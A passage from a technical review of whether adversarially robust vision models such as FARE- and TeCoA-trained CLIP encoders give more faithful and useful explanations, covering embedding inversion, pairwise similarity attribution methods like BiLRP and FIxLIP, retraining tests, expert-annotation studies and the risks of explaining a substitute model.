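But the two encoders still differ when the FARE loss is small. Even if their outputs matched on every clean photograph, they would differ on attacked ones, because the training is meant to change those outputs. Inversion also produces images that aren't in any photograph collection, and the loss doesn't directly limit how much the encoders differ on such images. Their test results show that they differ on clean photographs too.

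### Closer to human judgements, but less accurate at classification

Croce and colleagues trained several CLIP encoders with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for two passes through ImageNet. The table shows results for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional encoder. In the forced-choice tests, the attacker changes the reference image, which affects both comparisons. The classification rows are based on the similarity between images and class prompts.

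| Test | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, unaltered | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| NIGHTS, $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 | 0.0% | 74.3% | 81.9% |
| NIGHTS, $\ell_2$ attack of 3 | 0.0% | 66.1% | 78.5% |
| BAPPS, unaltered | 68.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| BAPPS, $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 | 0.0% | 19.0% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet classification | 71.8% | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| Classification, 13 other datasets | 71.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% |

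Adversarial training lowered classification accuracy, as it usually does, but improved agreement with human judgments of similarity on unaltered images. All four CLIP encoders improved by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points on both NIGHTS and BAPPS. DINO was already better on NIGHTS and gained less there, from 90.2% to 90.9%, but it rose from 71.5% to 74.4% on BAPPS.

The robustness figures for NIGHTS seem reliable. Running the attack on the FARE encoder for up to 1,000 steps instead of 100 lowered its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and an attack that needs no gradients found no further failures. On BAPPS, however, even the robust encoders did worse than chance under attack, so the attacker could usually reverse their choice.

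Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and leaves those that carry meaning. They did not test this, and their other results limit what it can explain. When they trained the encoders further on human judgements from NIGHTS, using LoRA, which learns small additions to a network's weights, ordinary CLIP reached 95.4%, FARE 95.3% and TeCoA 95.0%. When they froze the encoders and trained only a small network on top, ordinary CLIP reached 90.2%, behind FARE at 92.5% and TeCoA at 94.5%. The ordinary encoder can evidently extract the properties that people compare, but its embedding doesn't weight them as people do.

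The advantage of robust encoders also depends on the kind of similarity. In the THINGS test, which asks for the odd one out among three objects, FARE scored 51.2%, ordinary CLIP 50.7% and TeCoA 48.1%. On finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, ordinary CLIP did best, with a mean average precision (a measure of how highly the correct pictures rank) of 74.6, compared with 64.1 for FARE and 58.8 for TeCoA.

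The gain on NIGHTS is evidence that FARE changed the embedding. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, so the FARE encoder and ordinary CLIP must choose differently in at least 3.4% of the cases. In those cases, an explanation of the FARE encoder's choice can't explain ordinary CLIP's choice.

### Inverting an image embedding

To invert the embedding $\phi(x)$ of a photograph $x$, Croce and colleagues search for the image $\hat{x}$ that maximises $\cos(\phi(\hat{x}), \phi(x))$. They start from a uniform grey image with faint noise, which changes each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, and run 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They keep the result within an $\ell_2$ distance of 100 from the starting image.

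This limit excludes pictures with very strong contrast, since a picture made entirely of black and white pixels is at a distance of 194 from grey. The limit works as a weak prior, but it can't explain the difference between encoders, because Croce and colleagues used the same settings for all of them.

Reconstructing images from ordinary CLIP embeddings produced noise. The robust versions produced pictures with roughly the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes legible text, although the ConvNeXt-B embedding has only 640 entries. TeCoA's pictures were slightly sharper than FARE's. Pictures from robust DINO also showed features of the original, but they often had a pattern of square blocks, probably because this encoder processes an image in patches.

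When Croce and colleagues repeated the inversion from different random starts, the results differed mainly in small shifts and horizontal flips. If one run produces a dog facing left and another produces a dog facing right, and both images have almost the same embedding as the original, the embedding does not encode which way the dog faces. It does appear to encode the properties that recur in every run, such as the breed or the colour of the grass.

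The runs give stronger evidence about properties that vary than about those that recur. Two pictures with different orientations and matching embeddings show that orientation hardly matters, at least for that photograph. But a property that recurs in ten runs might still change in the eleventh. The runs also share a grey starting image, an optimiser and a distance limit, any of which could favour the same muted colours each time. One can test whether a property matters by editing it, for example by recolouring the grass in the original photograph and measuring how far the cosine similarity between the two versions falls below 1.

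In ordinary CLIP, a photograph's embedding can match those of noise images, so if any pixel array is possible, the embedding determines almost nothing a person can see. Among real photographs, though, CLIP's embeddings clearly distinguish dogs from trucks. Inversion considers all possible pixel arrays, whereas someone asking why two photographs are similar usually has only real photographs in mind. Robust training reduces the difference between these two cases because many of the noise images no longer share the photograph's embedding.

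### Do other encoders recognise the reconstructions?

To measure the quality of the inversions, Croce and colleagues used each of five encoders to invert 100 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They then used all five encoders to compute the similarity between each reconstruction and its original. In the table, each row corresponds to the encoder that produced the reconstructions, and each column to the encoder that compared them with the originals.

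| Reconstructed with | CLIP | CLIP, TeCoA | CLIP, FARE | DINO | DINO, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CLIP, FARE | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DINO, FARE | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Every encoder gave its own reconstructions a similarity close to 1 with the originals, so the optimiser succeeded even where the result was noise. The comparisons between CLIP and DINO are more informative because these models differ in design and training. Under ordinary DINO, reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had an average similarity of 0.07 to the originals, compared with 0.43 and 0.49 for those from the two robust CLIP encoders. The robust reconstructions therefore contain information about the originals that an unrelated encoder also detects. The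 test had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how recognisable the reconstructions are to people.

The first column shows how far FARE is from preserving the original model. Images reconstructed by inverting the FARE encoder have a similarity of 1.00 with the original photographs when measured by FARE, but 0.70 when measured by ordinary CLIP.

The second column shows that a cosine similarity means little without a baseline. The TeCoA encoder gave scores of 0.64 and 0.66 to the noise-like reconstructions from ordinary CLIP and DINO. For ordinary DINO, 0.49 was a high score for a reconstruction made with another model family. Scores from different encoders therefore can't be compared directly, and a user should first check what score each encoder gives unrelated pictures.

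### Inverting a text embedding

CLIP's text encoder maps to the same space as its image encoder, so one can also search for an image $x$ whose embedding matches a text $t$ by maximising $\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t))$. The same procedure produced mostly noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the robust versions it produced clearly recognisable features of the text, including famous paintings and public figures. Prompting with a person's name can therefore reveal that the model learned that person's appearance from its training data.

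Pictures optimized to match text embeddings were less realistic than those optimized to match image embeddings. Croce and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the shared space, so a picture's embedding can't get as close to a text embedding as it can to another picture's. The search also relies on the text encoder, which neither TeCoA nor FARE makes robust. An odd picture may therefore come from an unusual embedding of the prompt or from the image encoder responding to an odd pattern.

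Augmentations can also help produce readable pictures from a text, even without robust training. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) combined them with a robust CLIP encoder. At each step, the optimiser makes many altered copies of the picture and matches all of them to the text at once. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) also found that augmentations improve the result. Croce and colleagues tried the *CLIPAG* procedure with 32 copies, changing the colours, shifting the picture and cutting out parts. Even ordinary CLIP then gave interpretable pictures, although those from the robust encoders had much less fine-grained noise.

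Averaging over altered copies improves the pictures for a reason similar to SmoothGrad's. A noise pattern that works only at one exact position contributes little when the optimiser averages over shifted copies, while a dog remains recognisable in all of them. But the resulting picture matches the text under an averaged encoder, and CLIP doesn't normally average over altered copies when it compares two images. Croce and colleagues therefore preferred the direct search for studying the metric, even though its pictures look worse.

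### Why inversion does not explain a pair

Suppose two photographs of trucks carry the same logo, and their embeddings have length one. Each embedding has a component of 0.3 for the truck, a component of 0.9 for the logo, and a remainder of length 0.32 that is perpendicular to the other embedding's remainder. The cosine similarity is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 .$$

The logo contributes nine times as much to the similarity as the truck. Inverting either embedding would show a truck with a logo, because each embedding retains both. If the components were swapped, the truck would contribute 0.81, and the inversions might look much the same.

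One could instead change one of the photographs along a robust encoder's gradient to lower its similarity to the other. If the logo vanished first, that would suggest it mattered most. Croce and colleagues computed small changes of this kind, but to attack image search rather than to explain similarity. Methods that explain the similarity of a pair leave both images unchanged and divide the score among parts of the images.

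### Dividing the score among pairs of regions

In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) begin with an encoder that only multiplies the picture by a matrix $W$. The dot product of two embeddings is then

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle \, x_i \, x'_{i'} ,$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to pixel $i$. Every term belongs to a pair of pixels, one from each picture. An ordinary saliency map for the first picture adds up all the terms for pixel $i$, so it loses the information about what that pixel matched in the second picture.

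For a deep network, one can replace the products of columns with second derivatives of the similarity. Eberle and colleagues found these second derivatives unsatisfactory because they have the same noise as ordinary gradients, which gets worse with every layer. Their method, BiLRP, reduces the noise by changing how it passes the similarity score back through the network.

1. Compute the embeddings of both pictures.
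2. For each entry $m$ of an embedding, pass its value back layer by layer, down to the pixels. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed, with extra weight $\gamma$ on positive connections.
3. Multiply the two pixel maps for entry $m$, each pixel of one picture with each pixel of the other, and add the results over all entries.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 1, made up of contributions of 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 0$, it passes back 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution counts double, so the ratio is 6 to −2 and the neuron passes back 1.5 and −0.5. The total is still 1, but the positive and negative amounts are smaller and cancel less.

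In networks of ReLU units without added constants, BiLRP's contributions add up exactly to the similarity. This helps check the calculation but not whether the division is right, since both divisions in the example add up to 1. To have a known correct explanation to compare against, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a hand-written similarity function exactly. They report better explanations with a positive $\gamma$ than with $\gamma = 0$, where the method reduces to second derivatives.

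Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, average derivatives along a path instead. For inputs $a$ and $b$ with encoders $g$ and $h$, they choose uninformative references $r_a$ and $r_b$, such as a black image or a text of padding tokens. The contribution of feature $i$ of $a$ together with feature $j$ of $b$ is

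$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \Big( \sum_k J^a_{ki} \, J^b_{kj} \Big) (b - r_b)_j ,$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the derivative of embedding entry $k$ with respect to feature $i$, averaged over 50 steps on the straight line from the reference to the input. As the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out, BiLRP also multiplies two matrices of this kind, but obtains them from its layer-by-layer rules.

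Apart from numerical error, these contributions add up to

$$\big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big) \cdot \big(h(b) - h(r_b)\big),$$

which equals the similarity only if the references have practically no similarity to the inputs or to each other. For an image and a text this may be nearly true. For two images with the same black reference it can't be, because a black image has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. The map then explains how similarly the two photographs differ from a black image, which is close to the original question but not the same.

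Moeller and colleagues use image pairs as examples and report measurements for images paired with captions. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch their method ranked highest for a named object fell inside that object's bounding box in 79.0% of COCO cases, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. When a picture contained two named objects, one object's name and the other object's box often contributed negatively to the similarity, in 65.6% of cases for one model. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms or baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

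A contribution outside the object's bounding box may reflect a failure of the model rather than of the explanation. If CLIP recognises a baseball bat partly by the field, an accurate map should highlight the field. Replacing words in captions avoids this ambiguity. In 100 COCO captions, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object with a plausible but absent one. The similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the contribution between the object's word and its region in the picture. They still warn that the maps are not guaranteed to be faithful. One reason is that they usually attribute similarity to features in a late layer, where each patch already contains information from surrounding patches.

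*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the same attributions to predict what people look at. If the predictions matched people's gaze, CLIP would be a useful model of their behaviour, but this would not show that the attributions describe CLIP correctly.

### Covering parts of both inputs

The most direct approach uses no derivatives. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, cover random parts of an image and its caption and measure the similarity each time. Their method, FIxLIP, then looks for numbers $e$ that predict the similarity $\nu(M)$ when only the parts in the set $M$ are visible:

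$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij} .$$

$e_i$ is the effect of part $i$ on its own, and $e_{ij}$ is the additional effect of parts $i$ and $j$ together. The method finds both by least squares. Each part stays visible with probability $p$. A value such as $p = 0.7$ keeps the test closer to normal use, because a picture with most of its patches missing is unlike anything in the encoder's training data. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so 1,000 covered images and 1,000 covered captions give a million similarities from 2,000 encodings.

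With four numbers from the truck example, one can see what such an interaction measures. Suppose that covering a logo removes its component and leaves the rest of the embedding alone. The similarity is 0.90 with both logos visible and 0.21 with one covered. With both covered, it rises again to 0.47, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and without the logo the truck makes up a larger share of what remains. The joint effect of the two logos is

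$$0.90 - 0.21 - 0.21 + 0.47 \approx 0.96,$$

more than the whole score and more than the 0.81 from the dot product. Neither number is wrong. One divides up the score of the intact pictures, and the other describes how the score responds to covering.

Baniecki and colleagues compared methods on composite images of up to four objects from different ImageNet classes. The score is the share of all attribution that has the right sign, which is positive between an object and its own name and negative between an object and another name. Random attribution scores 0.25.

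| Method | One object | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single parts | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that score single parts did little better than chance with four objects, because they can't link each object to its own name. The method of Moeller and colleagues did best on this test, but it did much worse than FIxLIP at finding the parts of an image and caption whose removal changes the similarity most. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the method leaving out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the same image. In the tests by Moeller and colleagues, which changed only one of the two inputs at a time, their method usually did better than its competitors.

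FIxLIP also revealed a mistake that a map that scores each part separately would have obscured. In one image, the strongest link was between "doll" in the caption and a patch containing the word "dollar". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to an encoder for medical images and text.

Baniecki and colleagues use FIxLIP to explain only image–text pairs, but a second image could replace the caption. Two images with 49 patches each would have 2,401 pairs of patches between them, and two with 196 patches each would have 38,416. These counts matter because FIxLIP becomes less accurate as the number of parts grows. It also considers only two parts at a time, so it could miss a match that depends on three or more patches together.

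### Shared labels, logos and faces

The clearest findings on image pairs come from *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024). The study applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, using pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. The encoder correctly rated the X-rays in a pair as similar, but it based that rating on text-like annotations on both images.

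This could explain a fault in a COVID-19 classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall, but its false positive rate was 40% on the more varied of its two data sources. If annotations were common in that source regardless of diagnosis, an embedding dominated by them would make patients with and without COVID-19 hard to separate. BiLRP pointed to the problem without using diagnosis labels or information about the images' sources.

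Ordinary CLIP behaved similarly on photographs. Much of its similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks came from a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained without text, relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in them, and CLIP especially to faces. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these results to the training tasks. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match two crops of the same picture.

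The heat maps show where two pictures match but not which property of the region matters. A match between two logos could depend on the letters, the colour or the presence of text, and inversion with a robust encoder might help narrow this down. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck. The accuracy of a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the logo affects the embedding enough to cause errors. Confirming its role in the original pair would require covering the logo in one truck picture, then in both, and recomputing the similarity each time.

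## Whether explanations from robust models are faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model actually uses. If a heat map highlights a logo, for example, covering the logo and recomputing the embedding similarity tests whether the encoder relies on it. Much of the evidence about robust models is instead about plausibility, or whether an explanation looks sensible to people. An explanation is useful if it helps someone with a task, such as predicting the model's next mistake.

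An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two. Suppose a network that detects fractures in X-rays relies on a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images. An edge filter that traces every bone looks plausible as an explanation, but the network doesn't use the bones, and the tracing doesn't help a doctor find the break. A printout of all the network's weights is faithful, but nobody can read or use it. A second program might shade the quarter of the image where it predicts a break. The shading looks crude and reveals nothing about the first network, but it may help a doctor find more fractures.

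A map that highlights the marker would look wrong to the doctor, but it would be faithful to the network and useful to the engineer who has to fix it.

### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most saliency maps that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They chose plain input gradients because several methods that produce cleaner maps, such as guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, had failed a basic check in earlier studies. Those methods' maps changed little even when researchers randomised the network's weights.

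The test, DiffROAR, works as follows.

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of each picture's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the test accuracy for the top pixels.

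A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients reveal more about the label than those with the largest. The new networks are necessary because the original one was not trained on pictures full of blank pixels and might fail on them for that reason alone.

Standard ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when $k$ was under about 40, so their gradients ranked pixels worse than chance. A simpler standard network did no better than chance on pictures of clothing, though another scored above zero on SVHN house numbers. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the training budget. For one robust network on SVHN, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%.

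The test measures what a new network can learn from the surviving pixels, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the new network learns the same features as the original. The shape of the mask may also reveal the class. If a robust network's strongest gradients trace the outline of a frog, a new network could recognise the frog from the shape of the unmasked region, even if the pixel values inside it were useless.

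### A digit next to an irrelevant patch

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

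The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, in which the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they put the digit in the top block of every picture, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Five other attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, showed the same leakage on standard networks but not on robust ones.

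A still simpler dataset shows how this happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide standard network can also end up with equally large gradients at every position where a signal could occur. In their experiment, a network trained against changes of up to 0.35 per position highlighted only the position with the signal.

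If the signal is +1 and the attacker lowers all five numbers by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and has the wrong sign. If the network instead sets any number between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero and counts only the excess beyond those limits, the attacked signal of 0.65 still contributes 0.30, and the other four numbers contribute nothing. On the original input, this function's gradient is 1 for the signal and zero for the other four numbers.

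The standard network's gradient is correct as a derivative, because a slight change at an empty position would change the sum. It misleads a viewer who takes a large gradient to mean that this part of the picture supported the decision. Robust training makes that interpretation safer because the trained network no longer reacts to slight changes at empty positions. This agrees with the digit-and-letter experiment on the signal manifold.

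### Nine attribution methods on twelve networks

The advantage is much narrower for methods that don't rely on the input gradient. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet designs. They also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and attacked pictures. They applied nine attribution methods to 2,000 pictures and scored the maps in four ways:

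- The pointing game checks whether the most highlighted pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object.
- Localisation checks whether a box derived from the map overlaps sufficiently with the human one.
- Deletion removes the most highlighted pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. Lower is better.
- Insertion adds the most highlighted pixels first to a blank picture and measures the same area. Higher is better.

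| Attribution methods | Pointing game and localisation | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP) | Robust better | Robust better | Standard better |
| Based on the last convolutional layer (CAM, Grad-CAM) | No significant difference | Robust better | Standard better |
| Based on hiding parts of the picture (LIME, RISE and two others) | No significant difference | Robust better | Standard better |

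The opposite results for deletion and insertion come largely from the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. If the probability falls to zero in a straight line as pixels are removed, the areas under the curves are 0.45 and 0.28. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the robust network scores better. If the probability rises in a straight line as pixels are restored, the areas are the same, but a larger area is better for insertion, so the standard network scores better. Neither difference depends on the maps. Across networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between average confidence and average deletion score, and they advise against using either measure to compare networks whose confidence differs.

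The pointing game and localisation avoid this problem, but they assume that the network uses the object. Robust networks' better scores on these measures are therefore evidence that their explanations are plausible, but are evidence that the explanations are faithful only if the networks use the object.

Grad-CAM located 62% of objects on average across standard and robust networks, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. Someone who only wants a heat map that finds the object can therefore use Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. But *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that Grad-CAM gets its smooth maps by in effect explaining a simplified substitute for the network, which makes the maps less faithful to the network itself. The paper calls this loss of faithfulness the "explanation gap".

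### Smoothing the model or the explanation

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) warn that making an explanation method more robust, so that its output changes less when the picture changes slightly, can make it less faithful. This seems at first to contradict the favourable results. They proved the trade-off for SmoothGrad and tested it on six explanation methods and four network designs.

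The warning is about smoothing explanations, though, and does not show that adversarial training makes explanations less faithful. Tan and Tian also proved that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model gives stable explanations without additional measures.

A function of one variable illustrates both points. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(50x),$$

which has the slope $1 + 5\cos(50x)$. The slope swings between −4 and 6, so a faithful explanation must also change abruptly. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives about $1 + 0.22\cos(50x)$, which stays between 0.78 and 1.22. This explanation is stable and easy to read, but at $x = 0.063$ it is positive while the true slope is −4. If training had removed the ripple and left $f(x) = x$, the explanation would be a constant 1, which is both stable and correct.

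Some smoothing can make explanations more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured infidelity, an explanation's error in predicting how a perturbation will change the output. As gradients on MNIST were smoothed more strongly, infidelity first fell and then rose, while the explanations kept getting more stable. An adversarially trained network had lower infidelity than a standard one for every explanation method tested. Robust training would have this effect if it makes the output closer to linear around each picture, since a gradient then predicts changes over a longer distance.

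### A surgeon's annotations

A specialist's marks on an X-ray provide a stricter test of plausibility than a box around a dog. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of five robust networks and one standard network, all trained on ImageNet, to detect fractures in X-rays. An orthopaedic specialist marked the regions that mattered for diagnosis in 69 X-rays. The last column shows the share of marked points that fell within the top 15% of pixels in the saliency map. A random map would cover 15% of them on average.

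| Network | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 | Marked points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 60.9% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0.0% | 25.8% |

All five robust networks agreed with the specialist much better than the standard one did. With integrated gradients, the standard network's maps covered 10.6% of the points, fewer than a random map would.

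The comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness, because the only standard network also had a different design and was less accurate. Among the robust networks, more robustness did not always mean better coverage. The paper also describes its experts inconsistently, as one surgeon in the abstract, a radiologist in the introduction and two surgeons in the evaluation. Najafi and colleagues removed rotated and duplicate images from the test set before annotation. If the training set also contained copies of test X-rays, the reported accuracies are too high.

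Above all, coverage measures agreement with an expert. Najafi and colleagues did not compare how hiding the fractures in the marked regions affected each network, or test whether the maps helped surgeons find more fractures.

### Adding an explanation target to adversarial training

Robust training doesn't specify which image regions a network should use, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added this as a separate goal in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their method, EGAT, penalises changes in both the prediction and the Grad-CAM map when an attack alters the picture. Another loss pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a guide map of the important regions. To avoid the cost of human annotation, they use a greyscale version of the picture as the guide.

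This guide is questionable because it treats bright areas as important. It would direct the network to the wall in a photograph of a black dog in front of a white wall. When Chen and colleagues used human-labelled guides instead, accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar collection rose from 46.6% to 56.8% in one test, so the quality of the guide matters.

EGAT was far more robust than ordinary training on all eight sets of photographs tested, including camera-trap images of animals. Its explanations were scored on two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class probability after removing the highlighted region, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so a small drop is good. Compared with ordinary training, EGAT improved comprehensiveness on seven of the eight sets but worsened sufficiency on seven.

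On one camera-trap set, comprehensiveness rose from 54.5 to 86.5 points with EGAT, and sufficiency rose from 26.3 to 51.3. Scores like these are weak evidence that the maps became more faithful, because a network that loses confidence whenever part of a picture is missing would score high on both measures, whatever the map highlighted.

Adding the greyscale guide map improved comprehensiveness on four sets and worsened it on the other four. It improved sufficiency on only two. Most of the gain in robustness remained without the guide, so these results support adversarial training more than they support the guide.

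### Do the explanations help people?

The most direct test would be to show people explanations from either a robust or a standard network, then ask them to predict that network's answers on new pictures or find its faults. No such comparison seems to have been published for image classifiers. Gaziv and colleagues showed that altering a picture using a robust network's gradients can change which animal people report seeing, but their participants did not have to understand the network. Nourelahi and colleagues considered human studies more objective, but too expensive for so many combinations of network and explanation method.

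Experiments on explanations in general give reason for caution about their usefulness. Shah and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which showing people explanations did not make them more accurate at a classification task. They also cite a study in which participants failed to identify defective models from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) discusses an experiment in which people tried to edit texts to change the output of BERT, a language model. Explanations of individual predictions from LIME and integrated gradients did not help them lower the model's confidence. They did significantly better with the coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The linear model could only approximate BERT's computation, so an explanation doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Only an experiment with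 people can show whether a cleaner gradient map helps them.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Nourelahi and colleagues compared networks that show how much adversarial training could lower accuracy on ImageNet. They measured robustness with $\ell_2$ attacks of length 3.

| Design | Standard | Robust | Loss in points | Robust network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 39.8% | 16.7 | 22.3% |
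| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 50.9% | 18.8 | 31.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 50.4% | 21.5 | 29.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 56.3% | 19.9 | 36.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 11.0 | 41.8% |

Newer designs lose less accuracy. The Swin transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, lost only 7 points and was still slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 in the table. The budgets use different norms, so the design may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

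The loss generally grows with the training budget. For the bird classifiers of Aggarwal and colleagues, it rose from about 2 to 11 points. Even the smallest budget improved the maps, but in the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, larger budgets gave better pixel rankings, so the smallest budget that gives readable maps may not give the most faithful ones. These results come from smaller tasks than ImageNet, and the loss there may be different.

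AdvProp is an alternative for users who can't accept any loss of accuracy. The better of the two AdvProp networks was 77.3% accurate, about a point above the standard ResNet-50. Both AdvProp networks located objects better than the standard network but less well than the robust one.

### Explaining a different model

Because of this drawback, a company might keep its standard network in use and show explanations from a robust one. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes making a model robust before explaining it as a natural strategy, but names retraining time as a major downside. A more serious problem is that if the original network still makes the decisions, the explanations describe a different model.

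The standard ResNet-50 in the table is 19.9 percentage points more accurate than the robust one, so on at least 19.9% of the pictures the standard network is right and the robust one is wrong. For those pictures, the robust network's explanation accounts for a different decision from the one the standard network made.

Even when two networks give the same answer, an explanation of one may not apply to the other. One network might recognise aeroplanes by their wings and another by the blue sky, and both would be right on nearly every photograph. Only pictures that separate the two cues, such as an aeroplane in a hangar or an empty sky, would reveal the difference. Adversarial training is also meant to change which cues a network uses. If the standard network relies on a faint texture, the robust network has probably stopped using it, and its clean map will then leave out the cue that an auditor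 of the standard network should find.

This problem doesn't arise if the robust network itself makes the decisions. Its explanations still need a faithfulness test, but they at least describe the right model. Using the robust network for decisions is attractive where it loses little accuracy or has to withstand attacks anyway.

A robust substitute can also be acceptable if tests show that it agrees with the original on the point in question. One would edit the cue that the explanation highlights, for instance by removing the sky, and check that both networks' outputs change by similar amounts. Matching predictions on test photographs is not enough. Training the substitute to imitate the original helps but does not guarantee agreement, as the differences between FARE and ordinary CLIP showed.

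A robust network can also suggest a hypothesis to test on the deployed network, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark. This weaker use does not assume that the two networks agree. If the deployed network does not react, only the time spent on the test is lost.

An explanation from a robust substitute is not acceptable as the only explanation of an individual decision, such as a diagnosis, because the patient and the doctor need the reasons of the network that made it. It is also unsuitable for showing that a deployed network does not use a forbidden cue. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* warns of "fairwashing", in which a developer who doesn't want to remove a bias supplies explanations that conceal it. A robust substitute could also conceal a bias, even if the developer meant well, and so could a helper network that adds its own features to a counterfactual.
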